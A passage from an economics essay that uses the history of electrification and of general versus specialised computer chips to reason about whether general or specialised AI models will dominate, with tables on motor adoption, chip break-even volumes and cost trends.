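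Electric wires removed this restriction. Even if the generator, wires and motors lost a third of the power, a central station could power the hundred workshops with 2,250 pounds of coal an hour, less than a third of what their own engines would burn. Small electric motors are also about as efficient as large ones. In 1891 the engineer Louis Bell reported that electric power commonly cost $6 per horsepower per month. At that price, he said, five horsepower cost no more per day than the wages of the man who tended a small steam engine.

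### From the factory's generator to the central station

Large factories had less to gain because their own steam engines were already efficient and the young electricity companies often could not supply enough power. When these factories did adopt electric motors, many generated their own current. The following shares come from Devine's figures for the capacity of engines and motors in American factories.

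| Year | Machinery driven by steam | Machinery driven by electric motors | Motor capacity running on purchased power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1899 | 81% | 5% | 37% |
| 1909 | 65% | 25% | 36% |
| 1919 | 39% | 53% | 57% |
| 1929 | 16% | 78% | 64% |

Factories adopted electric motors before most of them relied on central power stations. In the ten years to 1909, their motor capacity rose almost tenfold, but the share running on purchased power did not rise. Factories shifted to purchased power in the following decade, after two technical improvements. Alternating current let power companies send electricity economically over long distances, so they could build fewer, larger stations. Steam turbines cost less per unit of capacity than steam engines, and their unit cost fell faster with size.

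Even then, electricity companies grew more by supplying new customers than by replacing factories' own generators. Between 1907 and 1929, factories' generating capacity rose more than fivefold, from 1,350 to 7,467 megawatts, while the electricity companies' capacity rose elevenfold, from 2,708 to 29,828 megawatts. Few manufacturers would scrap a working generator, so the companies sold mainly to new factories and to small firms that could not afford a power plant. A firm that already owns a working specialised AI model has the same reason to keep it.

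Railways, mines and other large users outside manufacturing also had their own power plants. In 1907 these plants had a capacity of 2,748 megawatts, slightly more than all the electricity companies combined. By 1929 their capacity had fallen to 1,398 megawatts. This decline suggests that the size of a single use was not enough to justify a dedicated supply, since these users would otherwise have been among the last to give theirs up. A kilowatt-hour from a railway's own station moved a train no better than one from a central station, provided that the voltage and type of current suited the motor, so d in the inequality was close to zero.

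### Insull's customers

A central station also made better use of its equipment by serving customers who needed power at different hours. Samuel Insull, who became president of the Chicago Edison Company in 1893, built his business on this by combining small electricity companies into one large system and seeking a mix of customers, including factories, streetcar lines and homes. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) describes how Edison's company was already promoting motors in the 1880s because they ran by day, when its generators were not needed for lighting.

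Suppose a factory needs 100 kilowatts for ten hours during the day, and a group of homes needs 100 kilowatts for five hours in the evening. Owning a kilowatt of capacity costs 15 cents a day, whether or not anyone uses it.

| Supply | Capacity | Power used per day | Cost of capacity per kilowatt-hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factory alone | 100 kilowatts | 1,000 kilowatt-hours | 1.5 cents |
| Homes alone | 100 kilowatts | 500 kilowatt-hours | 3 cents |
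| Both from one station | 100 kilowatts | 1,500 kilowatt-hours | 1 cent |

The station can charge both customers less than it would cost them to own their equipment, and still make a profit. The whole saving comes from their using power at different hours. On a December afternoon, though, the homes may turn on their lights before the factory closes. If the two overlap even for half an hour, the station needs 200 kilowatts, and the average cost of capacity rises to 2 cents, the same as with separate supplies. Adding another factory with the same hours would not help, so Insull needed customers with different hours as well as more customers. A provider that pools demand for AI models also gains when its customers' busy hours differ.

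### One large engine gives way to many small motors

Factory motors became smaller while power stations grew. At first, manufacturers replaced the steam engine with a large electric motor and kept the shafts and belts. In some textile mills, a single motor drove more than a thousand looms. Manufacturers later divided the machines into groups, each with a shorter shaft and its own motor. In the early 1890s, General Electric's plant at Schenectady had 43 motors turning about a mile of shafting. Finally, manufacturers put a separate motor on each machine, which became the usual arrangement after the First World War.

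This last step lost some of the saving from pooling. A motor on a single machine has to meet that machine's highest demand, while a motor that drives a group has to meet only the group's average demand plus a safety margin, because the machines rarely all work at full power at once. Devine found that separate motors often needed five to seven times the capacity of one shared motor.

Giving each machine its own motor saved energy. When the US Government Printing Office ran 13 presses from a shared motor, each impression took 0.553 watt-hours, compared with 0.485 when every press had its own. With only five presses working, the shared motor used over 0.83 watt-hours per impression, while the separate motors still used 0.485. But fuel or purchased electricity was usually only 0.5 to 3 per cent of a factory's production costs, so this saving alone could not justify rebuilding the plant.

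Manufacturers gained much more from rearranging their work. Without shafts overhead, they could place machines in the order they were used, install cranes and let in more light. The printing office reported 15 per cent more output, and an engineering professor told a meeting in 1901 that gains of 20 to 30 per cent were common. The superintendent of the Baldwin Locomotive Works said he would have chosen electric drive "even if they required several times the power" of shafts and belts. These witnesses were mostly enthusiasts, and some were selling electrical equipment, but national figures are consistent with their accounts. Output per hour worked in American manufacturing grew by 1.3 per cent a year before 1919 and 3.1 per cent afterwards, though better management may also have contributed to the faster growth.

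The gains from electricity took decades to arrive, because factories had to change their buildings and machines as well as their power source. David (1989) used this history to suggest how long computers might take to raise productivity, and why their effect had so far been hard to see. Connecting a factory to the electricity supply was the cheap part of the change. In 1905 the Detroit Edison Company lent motors to manufacturers and installed them for free, because it expected to recover the cost from sales of power.

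Electricity also went together with more specialised machinery. A machine that did one job all day needed little speed adjustment, so it could use the cheap alternating-current motor, which ran at a nearly constant speed. Devine could not tell whether these motors caused the specialisation or resulted from it. A very large station supplied a general input to thousands of small machines, each built for a narrow task.

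### A processor instead of a dozen calculator chips

In 1969 the Japanese calculator company Busicom asked Intel, then a new maker of memory chips, to produce about a dozen custom chips for a family of printing calculators. Intel had few designers to spare. One of its engineers, Ted Hoff, proposed a simple processor that would read its instructions from a memory chip, so that a new calculator would need a new program instead of new circuits. Federico Faggin led the design of the resulting four-chip set. Its processor, the 4004, had about 2,300 transistors.

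Busicom at first had exclusive rights to the design. Intel gave Busicom a lower price in return for permission to sell the chip for other uses, and put the 4004 on general sale in November 1971. The same processor could now control a cash register or a set of traffic lights, and the firm making each product paid for its program. As in the platform argument, Intel did not have to know which of these products would succeed.

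The most common calculators, however, soon used dedicated chips. In 1971 the American firm Mostek made a single chip, also for Busicom, that did all the work of a basic pocket calculator. These calculators sold in enormous numbers and all did the same few sums, so the cost of designing a dedicated chip was small per calculator. The general processor was more useful for products that sold in smaller numbers or whose functions changed more often.

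General processors then improved for decades because their market was broad. Each improvement attracted more buyers, and their purchases paid for the next improvement. By one estimate, processors became about 400,000 times faster after 1971. A firm that designed its own chip in the 1990s therefore risked general processors overtaking that chip within a few years.

### When does a specialised chip pay?

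Thompson and Spanuth (2021) argue in *The Decline of Computers as a General Purpose Technology* that this cycle has begun to run in reverse. The performance per dollar of general processors improved by 48 per cent a year in the decade to 2004, but by only 8 per cent a year between 2008 and 2013. A buyer who waits ten years gets about 50 times as much performance for the same money at the first rate and about twice as much at the second, so a specialised chip now keeps its advantage for much longer.

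Their break-even condition compares the total work that a buyer gets from each kind of chip for the same money. Let Pₛ be the speed of a specialised chip and Pᵤ the speed of a general one today, and let general chips improve at a continuous rate r. T is the period over which one specialised chip costs as much as a series of new general ones. Adding up the work done over that period, the specialised chip is better value when

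Pₛ × T > Pᵤ × (e^(rT) − 1)/r.

If T is five years, the specialised chip has to be about 3.1 times faster when general chips improve by 48 per cent a year, but only 1.2 times faster when they improve by 8 per cent. If T is ten years, it has to be 12.6 times faster at the higher rate and 1.5 times faster at the lower.

The number of chips matters because it affects T. In 2018, developing and producing a specialised chip cost about $80 million with the latest technology, or $30 million with an older one. Spread over 15,000 chips, $80 million adds $5,333 to the price of each, but over a million chips it adds only $80. A specialised chip with few buyers is therefore expensive and has to stay ahead of general ones for longer. The table gives the number of chips a developer must make for specialisation to pay. The middle row comes from a presentation by Thompson (2020).

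| Advantage in speed | General chips improve 48% a year | General chips improve 8% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 100 times | 83,000 | 15,000 |
| 10 times | 167,000 | 27,000 |
| 2 times | 1,000,000 | 81,000 |

The slowdown makes the most difference to chips with a modest advantage. The required number falls by a factor of about 12 for a chip that is twice as fast, and by a factor of between five and six for one that is a hundred times as fast. The calculation gives specialised chips no advantage in manufacturing technology, since designers of either kind can use the newest available. It does assume that the buyer has programs that run on the chip, and writing these can be a serious obstacle. IBM, Sony and Toshiba developed a specialised processor called Cell, which appeared in the PlayStation 3 in 2006. They discontinued the line three years later, partly because it was hard to program.

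Thompson and Spanuth expect the remaining users of general processors to suffer when large customers leave, like the six small users in the example above. Manufacturers then have less revenue from new buyers to pay for improvements, and as improvement slows, more customers have a reason to leave. Some users can't switch to specialised hardware because their work gains little from it, their market is too small, or they can't pool their demand with similar users.

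The number of companies with a leading chip factory fell from 25 in 2002–03 to four by the mid-2010s, despite the use of specialised designs. A factory for the newest chips cost roughly $7 billion in 2017, and the fixed costs of manufacturing had been rising by 13 per cent a year while the market grew by 5 per cent. Many firms can design their own chips, but they depend on the same few manufacturers to make them.

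### Graphics processors and Google's TPU

Graphics processors, or GPUs, began as specialised chips for drawing images, mainly in computer games. A typical Nvidia GPU from 2016 did 3,584 calculations at once, compared with 28 for a general-purpose Intel processor of the same year, though each step took the GPU about three times as long. The GPU could also move nearly ten times as much data to and from memory per second. This design suits programs that repeat the same simple calculation on many numbers, where the numbers needed can be identified in advance.

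Neural networks need much the same kind of arithmetic as computer graphics. In 2012 a network called AlexNet, trained on GPUs, won a leading image-recognition contest with an error rate of 16.4 per cent, compared with 25.8 per cent for the best system of the year before. Nvidia later estimated that GPUs ran AlexNet more than 35 times as fast as a general processor. Researchers didn't have to pay to develop such a chip, because sales to gamers had already funded its development. They did need a convenient way to program it, and Nvidia's CUDA software provided one. A chip designed for one large market thus came to be used in many others, including weather forecasting and the search for oil.

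Google's Tensor Processing Unit (TPU) is a narrower chip, designed to do only the calculations for neural networks. Google decided to build it after calculating in 2013 that if people used voice search for three minutes a day, its neural networks would require twice as much data-centre capacity. Outside experts put the fixed cost at tens of millions of dollars, which Google could justify from its own demand alone. Google said the gain in performance was equivalent to seven years of normal progress in chips.

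The TPU fits Bresnahan and Gambardella's argument well, because one use had become large enough to justify the cost of its own hardware. But that use, running neural networks, includes translation, image search, speech recognition and now general-purpose AI models. A chip can be specialised in the arithmetic it does and still be useful to almost any customer. The return of specialised chips is therefore weak evidence that specialised AI models will follow. These chips may even help general models by making the calculations they need cheaper.

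### Electricity, chips and AI models compared

| | Electricity | Computer chips | AI models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared fixed cost | Stations and wires, which must grow with demand | Designing the chip and building factories to make it | Training, which the developer pays for once, however many copies run |
| Pooling of demand | Large savings when customers need power at different hours | Little for chips in people's own devices, more in data centres | Large savings for general models or a shared base, whether large or small |
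| Cost of adaptation | Low to connect, high to redesign a factory | Mainly writing programs, which is difficult for unusual chips | Often just instructions or fine-tuning, plus testing |
| Largest single use | Large, but gains little from a dedicated supply | Graphics, then neural networks, which gain a great deal from dedicated chips | Probably programming, where the gain from a dedicated model is uncertain |
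| Speed of improvement | Fuel efficiency of generation rose just over fourfold between 1905 and 1955 | 48 per cent a year for general processors around 2000, then 8 per cent | Cost of a given test score fell about five- to twelvefold a year in 2024–25 |

AI models' rate of improvement is closest to that of general processors in the 1990s, though AI models have improved far faster. Gundlach and colleagues found that costs fell fivefold a year for science questions. At that rate, Thompson and Spanuth's condition implies that a specialised model that has to last two years must start with about 7.5 times the performance per dollar of a general one, compared with about 1.5 times for a specialised processor in the 1990s. The comparison is rough, because a firm can often adapt the next general model cheaply, whereas a chip designer has to pay for a new chip. But it suggests that specialised models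 would become much more attractive if general ones improved more slowly.

Programming made up more than half of OpenRouter's traffic by late 2025, so it may already be large enough to test the other half of the argument. Whether it can support specialised models depends on d, the extra cost or lower quality of a general model for each unit of work. Programming is itself broad work, so d may be small.

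### Where the comparison fails

Power stations and AI models are large for different reasons. A large station makes the same electricity as a small one at a lower cost. A large model usually costs more to run per token, and customers pay for it because its answers are better. The closest equivalent to the central station is the data centre, which combines the demand of many customers and can run models of any size. Insull's success is therefore good evidence for sharing computing equipment, but little evidence for building very large models.

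Time and distance constrain AI less than they constrained electricity. Insull's stations had to generate power at the moment customers used it, and his wires reached only one region. A data centre can postpone some work, such as summarising a large archive, until demand is low. It can also take requests from other time zones, so a provider can pool demand more widely than an electricity company could.

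The greatest difference between a model and a power station is that a developer can copy a finished model for almost nothing, though running the copy takes more chips. An electricity company that wants a second power station has to pay for all of it again. In this respect, a model is closer to a chip design, which also costs a lot to produce once and much less to reproduce. Customers of open-weight models can also choose between suppliers, whereas electricity customers often had only one because stations and wires cost so much.

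Distillation, in which a large model's answers can help to train its smaller competitors, has no equivalent in electricity and only a distant one in chips. Factories' own generators competed with Insull's central station, but factory owners learned nothing about building generators from buying his power, and the station did not make generators any cheaper to build.
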